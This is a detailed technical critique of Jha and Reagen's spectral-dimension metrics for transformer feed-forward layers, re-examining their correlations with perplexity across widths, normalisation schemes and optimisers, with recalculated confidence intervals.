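Jha and Reagen calculated the correlations across the eight finished widths for four types of FFN, all in GPT-2 models with LayerNorm:

| Metric | GELU | ReLU | GeGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE before | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.97 |
| SE after | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.57 | −0.85 |
| PR before | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| PR after | −1.00 | −0.97 | −0.94 | −0.89 |

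In the GELU models, the post-activation metrics correlate slightly more strongly than the pre-activation ones, the reverse of the within-run result. In the ReLU models, SE correlates more strongly after the nonlinearity and PR marginally more strongly before it. In both types of gated FFN, both metrics correlate more strongly before the nonlinearity. The better place to measure therefore depends on the comparison and the type of FFN. In ReLU models without LayerNorm, the pre-activation correlations weaken sharply, which changes the preference even more.

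Jha and Reagen write that the correlations across widths have a magnitude of at least 0.85, and that ReLU-type models without normalisation are the one notable exception. The correlation of −0.57 for post-activation SE in GeGLU contradicts this. They explain the exception by saying that the nonlinearity compensates for the missing normalisation, but that cannot apply to GeGLU models that have LayerNorm.

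The difference between SE and PR suggests that, in GeGLU, the strongest directions spread out as perplexity falls, while the rest of the spectrum changes less regularly. Post-activation PR, which depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues, still correlates with perplexity at −0.94.

In gated FFNs, the recorded pre-activation leaves out W_up x, which helps determine the post-activation. This omission may also weaken the correlation. Measuring W_gate x and W_up x separately would show whether it does.

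These weaker results matter in practice because many recent language models use SwiGLU. The near-perfect post-activation correlations come from plain GELU and ReLU networks, which are less representative of those models.

### Width changes loss and dimension together

Wider FFNs usually predict better and have more directions available, so rank and perplexity could be correlated here even if higher rank doesn't improve predictions.

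Widening the FFN by d adds 768 × 768 weights to both W_up and W_down in each of the 12 transformer blocks, for a total of 14.2 million parameters. Jha and Reagen's figure of 125 million parameters for their GPT-2 is the size at the standard width. With plain FFNs, the eight models range from about 83 million to 182 million parameters.

The post-activation PR of the GELU models rises almost in step with width. The table gives the published median over the 12 layers, with the model size and the share of D calculated from it:

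| FFN width | Entries (D) | Approximate parameters | Median PR after | PR as a share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d | 768 | 83 million | 292 | 38% |
| 2d | 1,536 | 97 million | 573 | 37% |
| 3d | 2,304 | 111 million | 831 | 36% |
| 4d | 3,072 | 125 million | 1,002 | 33% |
| 5d | 3,840 | 139 million | 1,275 | 33% |
| 6d | 4,608 | 153 million | 1,562 | 34% |
| 7d | 5,376 | 167 million | 1,721 | 32% |
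| 8d | 6,144 | 182 million | 1,822 | 30% |

Jha and Reagen's table of PR values lists the third width as 2,048, but elsewhere they give it as 2,304, which is three times 768. The correlation between width and median PR is 0.99 with either number.

If PR correlates with width at 0.99 and with perplexity at −1.00, then width must also correlate strongly with perplexity. Allowing for rounding, that correlation has to be about −0.97 or stronger, provided that the published correlations combine the layers in roughly the same way as the median. A designer could therefore rank these eight models almost as well by reading D from the configuration as by measuring activations.

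The pre-activation metrics seem better protected from this problem, because z varies in at most 768 directions at every width. But width can raise PR even below that limit. Take the random layer from the earlier estimate, with its input spread evenly over 768 directions. If it has D neurons, its PR before the nonlinearity is about

768 D / (768 + D)

This gives 384 at a width of 1d and 683 at 8d, because more random weight vectors cover the 768 directions more evenly. After GELU, the PR of the same layer rises from about 500 to about 1,180 over the same widths. Both measures therefore increase with width before any training.

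Training makes the effect of width on PR larger. The median post-activation PR of the trained models rises more than sixfold from 1d to 8d, compared with a little over twofold in the random layer. So width alone does not determine the exact PR, but it moves PR in the same direction as it moves performance.

The relationship between width and PR may also explain part of the weaker result for SwiGLU. In their earlier study of LLaMA-style models, which use SwiGLU, Jha and Reagen found that post-activation PR grew more slowly and less regularly with width. If perplexity falls smoothly as width increases, a metric that follows width loosely will also follow perplexity less closely. This does not explain the weak SE correlations, because the soft rank, the exponential of SE, followed width closely in that study.

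### Comparisons at equal width

A better test would compare models of the same width that perform differently. The GELU and ReLU models are one such pair, and the one with the higher post-activation PR has the lower perplexity.

*NerVE* also compares two GPT-2 models that differ in how they represent the order of tokens. Jha and Reagen trained both on 26 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 512 tokens. One model used rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the other used no positional encoding. The RoPE model kept a higher PR in the middle and deeper layers and reached a perplexity of 15.20, against 16.78 for the model without positional encoding.

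In both pairs, higher dimension goes with better prediction, but this would happen by chance one time in four if PR were unrelated to perplexity. The comparisons also do not show whether higher dimension caused the improvement. Information about token order helps a language model directly, and a better model may then use more directions.

Neither pair helps much in choosing between pre-activation and post-activation measurements. Jha and Reagen base their conclusions about the advantages of GELU and RoPE on the higher dimension after the nonlinearity, and they do not test whether the pre-activation metrics would have ranked the same models equally well.

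### How much eight models can show

A correlation from eight models is imprecise even without the problem of width. The usual way to estimate its uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = −0.85 and n = 8, the calculation is:

z = ½ ln(0.15/1.85) = −1.256

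standard error = 1/√5 = 0.447

95% interval for z = −1.256 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −2.133 to −0.380

Converting the two ends back to correlations gives an interval from −0.97 to −0.36. The same calculation for other values in the table gives:

| Correlation from eight models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| −0.57 | −0.91 to 0.23 |
| −0.85 | −0.97 to −0.36 |
| −0.89 | −0.98 to −0.50 |
| −0.97 | −0.99 to −0.84 |
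| −0.99 | −1.00 to −0.94 |

The interval for GeGLU's post-activation SE includes zero, so the data are compatible with either no linear relationship or a strong one. The value of −0.57 contradicts Jha and Reagen's summary of their table, but it does not show that SE is a poor guide for GeGLU models in general.

SwiGLU's SE correlations before and after the nonlinearity have overlapping intervals. The correlations could still differ, because both use the same eight perplexities and their errors are therefore related. A proper test would also need the correlation between the two SE measurements, or the individual values at all eight widths.

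Fisher's method assumes that the models are a random sample from a population in which the two quantities are jointly normal. Eight evenly spaced widths are not such a sample, so the intervals are only a rough indication of how little can be concluded from eight points. They also do not correct for the effect of width.

The wide range of widths may also make the correlations look more useful than they are for a typical design decision. A designer is more likely to compare similar models than two whose FFN widths differ by a factor of eight. Keeping only the widths from 3d to 6d would roughly halve the spread of a metric that rises evenly with width. If the relationship and the scatter around it stayed the same, a correlation of −0.85 would weaken to about −0.6, and one of −0.97 to about −0.9.

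Jha and Reagen conclude that short preliminary runs could be used to rank designs without training every model to the end. Their correlations across widths do not test this, because they compare final metrics with final perplexities. A test would compare metrics from early in training with final perplexity. It should also check whether those metrics predict final perplexity better than early loss does, since a model with lower loss after a short run may well remain ahead.

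### The same comparison in an image model

Jha and Reagen repeated the before-and-after comparison in MLP-Mixer, an image classifier that has no attention. Each block contains two small feed-forward networks. The token-mixing network combines information from different image patches, while the channel-mixing network processes each patch separately, as the FFN in a transformer does with each token.

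Their version had 12 blocks, vectors of 768 entries and a channel-mixing width of 3,072, the same dimensions as the standard GPT-2. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, for 120 epochs, or passes through the data. At six points during training, they computed the channel-mixing spectra from all 50,000 training images. Each image had 64 patches, which gave 3.2 million vectors per layer.

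The four versions used either GELU or ReLU in each of the two networks. In all four, SE and PR were higher after the channel-mixing nonlinearity than before it, and the gap grew quickly during the first 20 to 40 epochs. The rise in dimension therefore does not require attention or text.

In this model, ReLU in the channel-mixing network gave a higher post-activation PR than GELU, the reverse of the result in GPT-2. The ranking of activation functions by PR therefore varies between models, which again suggests that the learned weights strongly affect PR.

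The evidence on performance is inconsistent. In the text, Jha and Reagen state that ReLU in the channel-mixing network improved accuracy, and that the best version combined it with GELU in the token-mixing network. This version also had the highest post-activation PR and the lowest EEE. But their table of accuracies gives a different result:

| Channel-mixing | Token-mixing | Validation accuracy |
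|---|---|---|
| GELU | GELU | 66.96% |
| ReLU | GELU | 66.99% |
| GELU | ReLU | 67.86% |
| ReLU | ReLU | 67.20% |

In the table, the best version has GELU in the channel-mixing network. The version the text describes as best is only 0.03 points above the worst.

The two middle rows of the table may be in the wrong order. Jha and Reagen list the versions in the same order as the table, but according to their figure's caption, the third and fourth rows of the figure have ReLU in the channel-mixing network. If someone copied the accuracies in the figure's order, the version with the highest PR would have scored 67.86%, and the text would be correct. It is unclear from the paper which order is right.

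Whether GELU or ReLU in the channel-mixing network has the higher average depends on the order of the table's middle rows. In the table as printed, the two versions with GELU average 67.41% and the two with ReLU average 67.10%. If the middle rows are exchanged, the averages are 66.98% for GELU and 67.53% for ReLU.

The differences are small in either case. The best and worst versions differ by 0.90 points, while an accuracy of about 67% on CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images has a standard error of roughly 0.47 points from the choice of images alone. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty. We would need several runs of each version to tell whether the one with the highest PR is more accurate.

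## GPT-2 with normalisation layers removed or moved

The pre-activation and post-activation measurements differ most clearly in GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. Jha and Reagen removed LayerNorm from the same small GPT-2 design and trained it on the same Python code, again at eight FFN widths. In the ReLU models, perplexity had an almost perfect linear relationship with SE measured after the nonlinearity and none with SE measured before it.

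### What LayerNorm does to the FFN's input

LayerNorm works on one token's vector at a time. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and offset β to each entry:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + β

LayerNorm normalises every token's vector to length √d, about 27.7 in small GPT-2, before applying the learned scale. The FFN's input therefore depends on the direction of a token's vector but not its length. Without LayerNorm, the residual stream is the FFN's direct input, and tokens with long vectors contribute more of the variance in z.

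A few such tokens can dominate the spectrum. Suppose the first of every 128 tokens always has the same vector, while the other vectors spread evenly over all 768 directions. PR is about 730 if all the vectors have the same length, but only about 5 if the first token's vector is ten times as long as the others. First tokens have vectors of unusual length in ordinary GPT-2 models. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, this difference disappears in models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

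The effect of removing LayerNorm depends on how it is done. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* describes removing the layers from a trained small GPT-2 one at a time, with further training after each removal. The final loss on web text was 3.014, compared with 2.989 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced normalisation with a simpler function, tanh(αx) with a learned α, and matched or exceeded the performance of normalised transformers. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) improved on this with the error function, which is also S-shaped, and reached 82.8% accuracy in an image classifier that scored 82.3% with LayerNorm.

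Jha and Reagen removed LayerNorm without replacing it and trained from scratch. With GELU, perplexity rose from 2.714 to 3.223, an increase in loss of 0.17. Their findings describe models that train noticeably worse without LayerNorm. They may not hold for models that use tanh instead, which limits large entries and so would keep a few long vectors from dominating.

### GELU and ReLU respond differently

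Without LayerNorm, the GELU model's first six layers barely changed the spectrum, an effect Jha and Reagen call spectral inertia. The post-activation EEE was close to 1, the JS divergence was close to 0, and the SE curves before and after the nonlinearity largely overlapped.

They also trained models with ReLU and with a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. In both cases, PR rose by a factor of about 20 to 300 in the first two layers, and the JS divergence peaked at about 0.48.

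In *ReLU's Revival*, Jha and Reagen (2024) had already found that ReLU works better than GELU in models without LayerNorm, and that leaky ReLU becomes almost the same as ReLU when its negative slope is learned, because the slope settles near zero. They linked GELU's poor results to "entropic overload", in which many attention heads in the early layers spread their attention almost evenly over the preceding tokens throughout training. In *NerVE*, they describe spectral inertia as a consequence of this overload.

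The scale of the pre-activations suggests a simpler explanation. ReLU is equally nonlinear at every scale, because multiplying z by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. GELU is close to the line z/2 when z is small and close to ReLU when z is large, so its nonlinearity depends on the scale. The linear share introduced earlier, which measures how close a function is to a linear one, is 72% for GELU when the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1, and about 99% when the standard deviation is 0.1.

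In GPT-2's usual initialisation, the weights and the token vectors both start with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first FFN's pre-activations then have a standard deviation of about 0.55 with LayerNorm and about 0.016 without it. GELU's linear share is 81% with LayerNorm and 99.97% without it, while ReLU's is 73% in both cases. The early FFNs of a GELU network without LayerNorm would therefore start out almost linear, and a linear function passes a top-heavy spectrum on unchanged. The residual stream tends to grow as each block adds to it, which would fit with the inertia stopping after the sixth layer.

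This calculation applies only to the start of training, because the weights can grow later. Recording the standard deviation of z during training would show whether the early layers stay in the nearly linear range. Another test would be to start the GELU model with larger weights.

### What a 300-fold rise in PR means

The largest gains occur in layers where PR was very low before the nonlinearity. PR after the nonlinearity cannot exceed the FFN's width of 3,072, so a layer with a gain of 300 must have started with a PR of about 10 or less.

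Jha and Reagen interpret the gains as variance that ReLU moves into unused directions. But ReLU can also raise PR by deleting a dominant direction. For example, a layer might have 300 independent neurons with zero mean and unit variance, plus one neuron with a mean of −150 and a standard deviation of 30. That neuron has three quarters of the total variance, so PR is 1.8. After ReLU, it is almost always zero and the other 300 neurons have equal variances, so PR is 300. The gain is almost 170, although the 300 neurons already varied independently before ReLU. GELU would have the same effect here, because the dominant neuron's values are so far below zero.

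The published metrics don't distinguish these two cases because they contain no information about directions. It would help to know which neurons make up the leading direction before ReLU and how often those neurons are active.

### How much of the lost performance ReLU recovers

Jha and Reagen write that both ReLU variants reduce the perplexity gap to the LayerNorm baseline by about half. Their own figures support this only for plain ReLU:

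| Model | Perplexity | Gap to GELU with LayerNorm | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU with LayerNorm | 2.714 | – | – |
| ReLU with LayerNorm | 2.774 | 0.060 | – |
| GELU without | 3.223 | 0.509 | 0% |
| ReLU without | 2.988 | 0.274 | 46% |
| Leaky ReLU without | 3.081 | 0.367 | 28% |

If the baseline is instead the ReLU model with LayerNorm, the shares are 52% and 32%. ReLU's advantage over GELU is 7.3% here, close to the 8.2% that *ReLU's Revival* reports for the earlier experiments.

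The leaky ReLU model shows that performance can't be read directly from the spectra. Its early layers expanded the dimension much as the ReLU model's did, but it recovered far less of the lost performance. Leaky ReLU can reproduce ReLU exactly by learning a slope of zero, so its higher perplexity must come from training rather than from what the function can represent.

### The reversal across widths

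The table gives the correlations between final metrics and final perplexity across the eight widths. The intervals use the same method as before, with −1.00 treated as −0.995.

| Metric and activation function | Before | 95% interval | After | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE, ReLU | 0.03 | −0.69 to 0.72 | −0.99 | −1.00 to −0.94 |
| SE, leaky ReLU | 0.03 | −0.69 to 0.72 | −1.00 | −1.00 to −0.97 |
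| SE, GELU | −0.82 | −0.97 to −0.27 | −0.92 | −0.99 to −0.61 |
| PR, ReLU | −0.55 | −0.90 to 0.25 | −0.94 | −0.99 to −0.70 |
| PR, leaky ReLU | −0.60 | −0.92 to 0.18 | −0.99 | −1.00 to −0.94 |
| PR, GELU | −0.93 | −0.99 to −0.65 | −0.99 | −1.00 to −0.94 |

The reversal for SE is clear even with only eight models. The intervals before and after the nonlinearity are far apart for both ReLU variants. With LayerNorm, by contrast, the ReLU models had correlations of −0.98 and −1.00.

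The evidence for PR is weaker. The two intervals overlap between −0.90 and −0.70 in the ReLU models and are barely separate in the leaky ReLU models. The pre-activation PR may therefore still be moderately related to perplexity. The leaky ReLU models also add little independent confirmation if their slopes ended up near zero, as they did in the earlier work.

Jha and Reagen's plots of post-activation PR in the ReLU models extend to about 300 at the narrowest width and about 1,000 at the widest, so PR still grows as models get larger and better. Pre-activation SE evidently no longer does. The reversal could mean that only the post-activation spectrum still follows width, and a designer already knows a model's width.

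### The same change within single runs

The correlations over the checkpoints of each run also changed when LayerNorm was absent. The ranges below cover the eight widths:

| Metric | GELU without LayerNorm | ReLU without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| SE before | −0.84 to 0.15 | −0.26 to 0.56 |
| SE after | −0.86 to −0.25 | −0.95 to −0.83 |
| PR before | −0.78 to −0.20 | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| PR after | −0.92 to −0.71 | −0.95 to −0.69 |

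At every width, the pre-activation metrics correlated more strongly with the loss than the post-activation metrics did in the GELU models with LayerNorm, and less strongly in those without it.

In the ReLU models, PR before the nonlinearity has a positive correlation with the loss (0.74), so it tended to fall as the model improved. The correlation is fairly strong, but it has the opposite sign in models with LayerNorm, which makes this measurement hard to use as a monitor across architectures. Loss falls fastest at the beginning of training, so a brief early drop in PR might account for much of the correlation.

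### Does overcompensation explain the reversal?

Jha and Reagen's explanation starts from the view, set out on their project page, that attention makes the tokens' vectors more alike, which lowers their dimension, and that the FFN's nonlinearity raises it again. Without LayerNorm, they argue, ReLU has to "overcompensate" for a collapsed input in the early layers. The spectrum before ReLU then mostly reflects the collapse, and the spectrum after it shows what the rest of the network can use.

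This fits the large PR gains, but it doesn't easily explain why the order also changed within the GELU runs, where the early layers hardly expanded the spectrum. The lack of LayerNorm may therefore itself weaken the pre-activation measurements, whichever activation function follows, perhaps because the tokens' vectors vary in length.

The location of the gains is also a difficulty, because they occur in the first two of twelve layers. If SE in those two layers were similarly low at every width, the average over layers would fall by about the same amount in every model, which would barely affect the correlation. For the relationship to vanish, SE in the early layers must vary irregularly with width, or the later layers must lose the relationship too.

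Separate correlations for each layer would settle which of these happened. If the explanation is right, the pre-activation metrics should fail in the first two layers and still work in the others. A stronger test would put LayerNorm back in front of the first two FFNs only, which should restore the pre-activation correlations. Because a GPT-2 that lost its LayerNorm through fine-tuning performs almost normally, measuring both points in it would show whether the reversal comes from the missing LayerNorm or from training badly without it.

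### Constraining the FFN's weights

The eight-width comparison cannot show whether post-activation PR ranks models of equal width. In another *NerVE* experiment relevant to this question, Jha and Reagen constrained the FFN weights of the leaky ReLU model without LayerNorm in three ways. Weight normalisation learns the length and direction of each weight vector separately. Spectral normalisation limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any input. Hyperspherical normalisation fixes the length of every weight vector at 1.

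| Constraint on FFN weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 3.081 |
| Weight normalisation | 3.041 |
| Spectral normalisation | 3.000 |
| Hyperspherical normalisation | 3.122 |

Hyperspherical normalisation pushed post-activation PR above 600 but gave the highest perplexity, while spectral normalisation gave the lowest perplexity with a PR of about 200. Choosing among these models by post-activation PR would have selected the worst one, even though the same metric had a correlation of −0.99 with perplexity across widths. The spectrally normalised model still had a slightly higher perplexity than the unconstrained ReLU model, at 2.988.

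Because its EEE stayed high, Jha and Reagen attribute the poor result of hyperspherical normalisation to a few directions that continue to dominate. That cannot be true of a layer whose PR is above 600, because no direction can have more than 1/√PR of the variance, or about 4%. EEE can still be high in such a layer because it also depends on how many directions have almost no variance. If the variance is spread evenly over 600 of 3,072 directions and the rest have none, PR is 600 and EEE is 0.80.

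A spectrum with a PR of 200 can have a lower EEE than this if it has a long tail of weaker directions, which have little effect on PR. Spectral normalisation may have produced such a tail. Its printed post-activation EEE of about −0.45 does not show whether it did, because EEE cannot be negative. The number is probably the change in EEE across the nonlinearity.

Jha and Reagen recommend reporting all of their metrics together. Their results are weak evidence that EEE is the better metric, because they interpreted the metrics after seeing the perplexities of a handful of models, and those perplexities differ by at most 4%. A rule chosen in advance and applied to new models would be more convincing.

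### Moving LayerNorm

Most of the models discussed so far use PreLN, which normalises the copy of the residual stream that attention or the FFN reads. PostLN normalises the residual stream itself after each addition. MixLN uses PostLN in the earlier layers and PreLN in the deeper ones. Jha and Reagen report only post-activation spectra for these comparisons, so we cannot tell from them whether pre-activation or post-activation measurements work better. The comparisons do provide another test of post-activation PR at a fixed width.

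In GPT-2 at the standard width, models with higher median PR had lower perplexity, as expected. PreLN had a median PR of 1,002 and a perplexity of 2.714, MixLN had 274 and 2.808, and PostLN had 240 and 2.830. But while PR fell by a factor of more than four from PreLN to PostLN, perplexity rose by only 4%.

The gap in PR between PreLN and PostLN grows with width. From 4d to 8d, the median rises to 1,822 with PreLN but falls to 71 with PostLN. If the PostLN models still predict better as they get wider, PR would rank them in the wrong order. Comparing their perplexities at each width would test this.

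In LLaMA-style models, PostLN does not have this effect on PR. In their study of FFN width, Jha and Reagen found that post-activation PR under PostLN grew roughly with the square root of width, with exponents of 0.56 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.52 for the 130-million-parameter model. Perplexity fell as width increased, from 38.2 at 1d to 31.1 at 6d in the smaller model.

The best placement also varies with model size:

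| Model | PreLN | MixLN | PostLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 70 million | 34.2 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA, 130 million | 26.4 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA, 250 million | 24.5 | 24.2 | 1,427.9 |
| LLaMA, 1.3 billion | 21.2 | 1,457.1 | – |

Jha and Reagen find spectral differences that match the perplexities at each model size, but in different parts of the network. For the smallest model, they point to the deeper layers, where PreLN has low entropy. At 130 million parameters, PostLN has the stronger spectrum in layers 6 to 9, and they attribute PreLN's lower perplexity to the remaining layers. At 250 million, they use the middle layers as evidence in favour of MixLN. With this many layers and two metrics to choose from, some region will usually agree with the perplexities. Using the same summary for all the models, such as the median over layers, would remove this choice.

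Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rescales each vector without subtracting the mean of its entries, had less effect than moving LayerNorm. In GPT-2, the distributions of post-activation PR over layers overlapped substantially under the two methods. Individual layers changed more than this overlap suggests, as PR under LayerNorm accounted for only 14% of the variation in PR under RMSNorm with GELU, and 17% with ReLU. A diagnosis of a particular layer under one method may therefore not hold under the other, even when the overall distributions are similar.

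### When training collapses

Post-activation spectra distinguish the failed runs. In the PostLN model with 250 million parameters, training was stable at an FFN width of 1d but broke down at 2.67d and 4d. Jha and Reagen found that the hard rank in the failed runs fell to about a thousandth of the FFN's width or less within the first few thousand steps, or roughly three dimensions out of two or three thousand. A perplexity above 1,400 already makes the failure obvious, so hard rank would be useful here only if it showed the problem before the loss did.

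Constraining the FFN weights prevented the collapse:

| PostLN, 250 million parameters | 1d | 2.67d | 4d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 27.10 | 1,427.91 | 1,431.01 |
| Weight normalisation | 28.89 | 25.08 | 24.27 |
| Hyperspherical normalisation | 31.66 | 27.92 | 26.48 |

In the PostLN models at the two larger widths, weight normalisation gave a higher post-activation rank and lower perplexity than hyperspherical normalisation, whose hard rank was about 30% lower. In GPT-2 without LayerNorm, hyperspherical normalisation produced an unusually high rank but performed worst. It did better in nGPT, a GPT-2 variant that applies it to both weights and activations throughout the network. At 2.67d, nGPT had a perplexity of 13.60, against 14.05 for a standard GPT-2 with the same SwiGLU activation, and its post-activation spectrum was less concentrated. Higher post-activation rank therefore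 accompanied lower perplexity in the PostLN and nGPT comparisons, but higher perplexity in the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm.

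## One architecture trained with different optimisers

The comparisons so far changed the architecture, and often the FFN's width, which affects both dimension and perplexity. Changing only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, avoids this because every model has the same width. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (May 2026), Jha and Reagen measured PR before and after the nonlinearity in models trained with five optimisers. Pre-activation PR ranked the models exactly as perplexity did, but post-activation PR reversed the order of the best three.

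### How the optimisers update a weight matrix

Each training step computes a gradient matrix for every weight matrix, with the same shape as the weights. All the optimisers here average these gradients over recent steps to reduce noise, but they differ in how they turn the average into an update.

AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones.

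Muon works on the whole matrix. The singular value decomposition factors a matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values, which are the strengths of each pair of directions. Muon's update is roughly UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal. NorMuon also rescales the update for each neuron. Dion equalises the strengths too, but only within a limited number of directions at each step, set by its rank fraction. A 1,024 by 4,096 matrix has at most 1,024 singular values, so a rank fraction of 1/2 allows about 512 directions per update and 1/16 allows about 64.

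*Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (Naganuma, Gomezjurado and colleagues, 2026) describes such updates as steepest descent under different limits on the step. A simplified relative of AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient entry limits how much any single weight can change. A Muon-like update limits how much the step can stretch any input vector.

Suppose a gradient has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the FFN's inputs vary equally in all directions. A plain gradient step on W_up would produce changes in the pre-activations with variances in the ratio 100 : 1 : 0.01, which gives a PR of 1.02. Muon would make the singular values equal, so the three variances would also be equal and the PR would be 3. Trained weights combine thousands of updates, so this example does not predict the PR of a finished model, but it suggests why Muon might spread the variance more evenly.

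### Five optimisers at 350 million parameters

The models have 24 blocks, with d = 1,024 and D = 4,096. Their activation function is squared ReLU, max(0, z)². Jha and Reagen trained each model on 4.19 billion tokens of educational web text and recorded the spectra on about 10.5 million held-out tokens. The table gives medians over the 24 layers:

| Optimiser | Perplexity | PR before | PR after | Reinjection ratio |
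|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorMuon | 22.80 | 177.4 | 811.3 | 4.3 |
| Muon | 22.97 | 164.8 | 864.4 | 4.8 |
| Dion, rank 1/2 | 23.27 | 148.0 | 989.1 | 6.4 |
| Dion, rank 1/16 | 24.92 | 84.5 | 798.5 | 12.4 |
| AdamW | 28.35 | 28.0 | 546.7 | 51.9 |

Each reinjection ratio is the median of the per-layer ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the medians. For AdamW, the reinjection ratio is 51.9, while dividing the medians (546.7 by 28.0) gives 19.5. AdamW has the largest gain by either calculation.

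PR before the nonlinearity has a perfect rank correlation with performance. The soft rank and the other Rényi orders tested give the same ranking. PR after the nonlinearity has a rank correlation of 0.6, because Dion at rank 1/2 has the highest value but only the third-lowest perplexity.

If the rankings were unrelated, they would match perfectly for five models one time in 120, and their rank correlation would be 0.6 or more about 18% of the time. These odds overstate the evidence for the pre-activation measurement because the five optimisers are not independent cases. NorMuon is a variant of Muon, and two of the five are the same optimiser with different settings.

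Across all five models, the Pearson correlation between perplexity and PR, calculated from the table, is −0.97 before the nonlinearity and −0.88 after it. Without AdamW, the pre-activation correlation is −0.99, but the post-activation correlation weakens to −0.33. Post-activation PR therefore separates the AdamW model from the others but is a weak guide to how the other four rank by perplexity.

Among the five trained models, higher PR goes with lower perplexity, but all five have lower PR than an untrained, random layer of the same size. The earlier Hermite calculation gives such a layer a PR of about 820 before squared ReLU and 2,000 after it, if its inputs are spread evenly over 1,024 directions.

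### Repair and refinement

Jha and Reagen interpret AdamW's large reinjection ratio as compensation for a collapsed spectrum. Their earlier paper, *NerVE*, called this "repair" and contrasted it with the "refinement" of an already well-spread spectrum, which it attributed to Muon. On this reading, a large gain is a warning sign, because the FFN's nonlinearity is undoing a problem that training created.

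The ratio adds little to the pre-activation measurement, because PR varies across the five models by a factor of 6.3 before the nonlinearity and only 1.8 after it. Squared ReLU is also the same fixed function in every model, so it cannot adapt to compensate for a poor spectrum.

The Hermite rule does show that something unusual happens under AdamW. If the pre-activations are Gaussian with zero mean and equal variances, the nonlinearity turns each correlation r into

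f(r) = s r + (terms in r², r³, …)

where s is the linear share of σ and no coefficient is negative. PR is D² divided by the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs. Squaring f(r) and summing gives s² times the old sum, plus multiples of the sums of r³, r⁴ and so on. None of these sums can be negative, because raising the entries of a correlation matrix to a whole power gives another correlation matrix, whose entries add up to the variance of a sum. The PR gain therefore cannot exceed 1/s².

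For squared ReLU, s is 8/(5π), or 0.51, so the limit is 3.9. The median gains of NorMuon (4.3) and Muon (4.8) are only slightly above the limit, but AdamW's is 13 times the limit. Most of AdamW's gain must come from features the rule leaves out, such as neurons with different means or variances, or a few tokens with extreme values.

One possibility is that, as in the earlier case, ReLU sets a dominant neuron's output to zero. "Repair" would then mean removing a large component rather than restoring lost directions.

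### The earlier explanation from post-activation spectra

In *NerVE*, published two months earlier, Jha and Reagen relied on the other measuring point. Their 350-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 33.24 with AdamW, 25.68 with Muon and 27.68 with Dion. The optimisers ranked in the same order in two sets of 160-million-parameter models, with contexts of 512 or 1,024 tokens.

They linked this order to two features of the post-activations. Muon had the flattest spectrum, as measured by EEE, and the highest PR in the middle layers. Dion's PR was high mainly in the early layers, where high PR was not associated with the lowest perplexity.

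The two accounts are compatible. If the early layers also cause the high median for Dion at rank 1/2 in the later experiment, PR in the middle layers might still rank all five optimisers correctly. The published medians combine all 24 layers, so they can't be used to check this.

In *NerVE*, Muon also had the highest PR before the nonlinearity in almost every layer, followed by Dion and then AdamW, so one pre-activation rule fits both papers without selecting layers. The post-activation explanation rests on three optimisers, whose order would match the perplexity order by chance one time in six. Being free to choose the metric and the group of layers makes a chance match more likely.

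None of the other optimiser comparisons in *NerVE* contradicts the usual association between higher post-activation PR and better generalisation. Adafactor, which saves memory by storing a compressed record of past squared gradients, gave GPT-2 a higher post-activation PR than AdamW, but *NerVE* compares only their spectra. In the MLP-Mixer image classifier, ordinary gradient descent with momentum had a higher post-activation PR than Adam throughout training and reached 68.07% accuracy against Adam's 66.96%. This supports the association, although one run of each is weak evidence for a difference of about one point.

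### Equal loss with different geometry

If AdamW's spectra differ from those of the other optimisers only because models learn more slowly with it, the spectra should become more similar as its loss falls. Jha and Reagen tested this by training 160-million-parameter models with AdamW for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000, which brought perplexity close to that of Dion at rank 1/16 after 6,000 steps.

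They repeated the training at eight FFN widths, from 1d to 8d, and fitted a power law, PR ∝ D^β, to the post-activation PR averaged over layers. PR grows in proportion to width when β is 1 and does not change with width when β is 0.

| | AdamW, 6,000 steps | AdamW, 12,000 steps | Dion at rank 1/16, 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity at 1d | 38.15 | 34.25 | 34.18 |
| Perplexity at 4d | 34.34 | 30.47 | 30.66 |
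| Perplexity at 8d | 32.43 | 28.29 | 29.23 |
| PR exponent | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| R² of the PR fit | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Soft-rank exponent | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Longer training widened the gap between AdamW's exponent and Dion's. An eightfold increase in width raises PR by a factor of 2.8 with Dion's exponent, but by only 6% with AdamW's after 12,000 steps. AdamW's exponent of 0.03 is imprecise, since the R² shows that width explains almost none of the variation in PR. The soft rank kept growing with width, so the extra width mostly added weak directions.

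AdamW has the lower perplexity at seven of the eight widths, by about 3% at the two largest. This difference counts further against post-activation PR as a measure of quality, because PR fails to grow in the models that predict slightly better.

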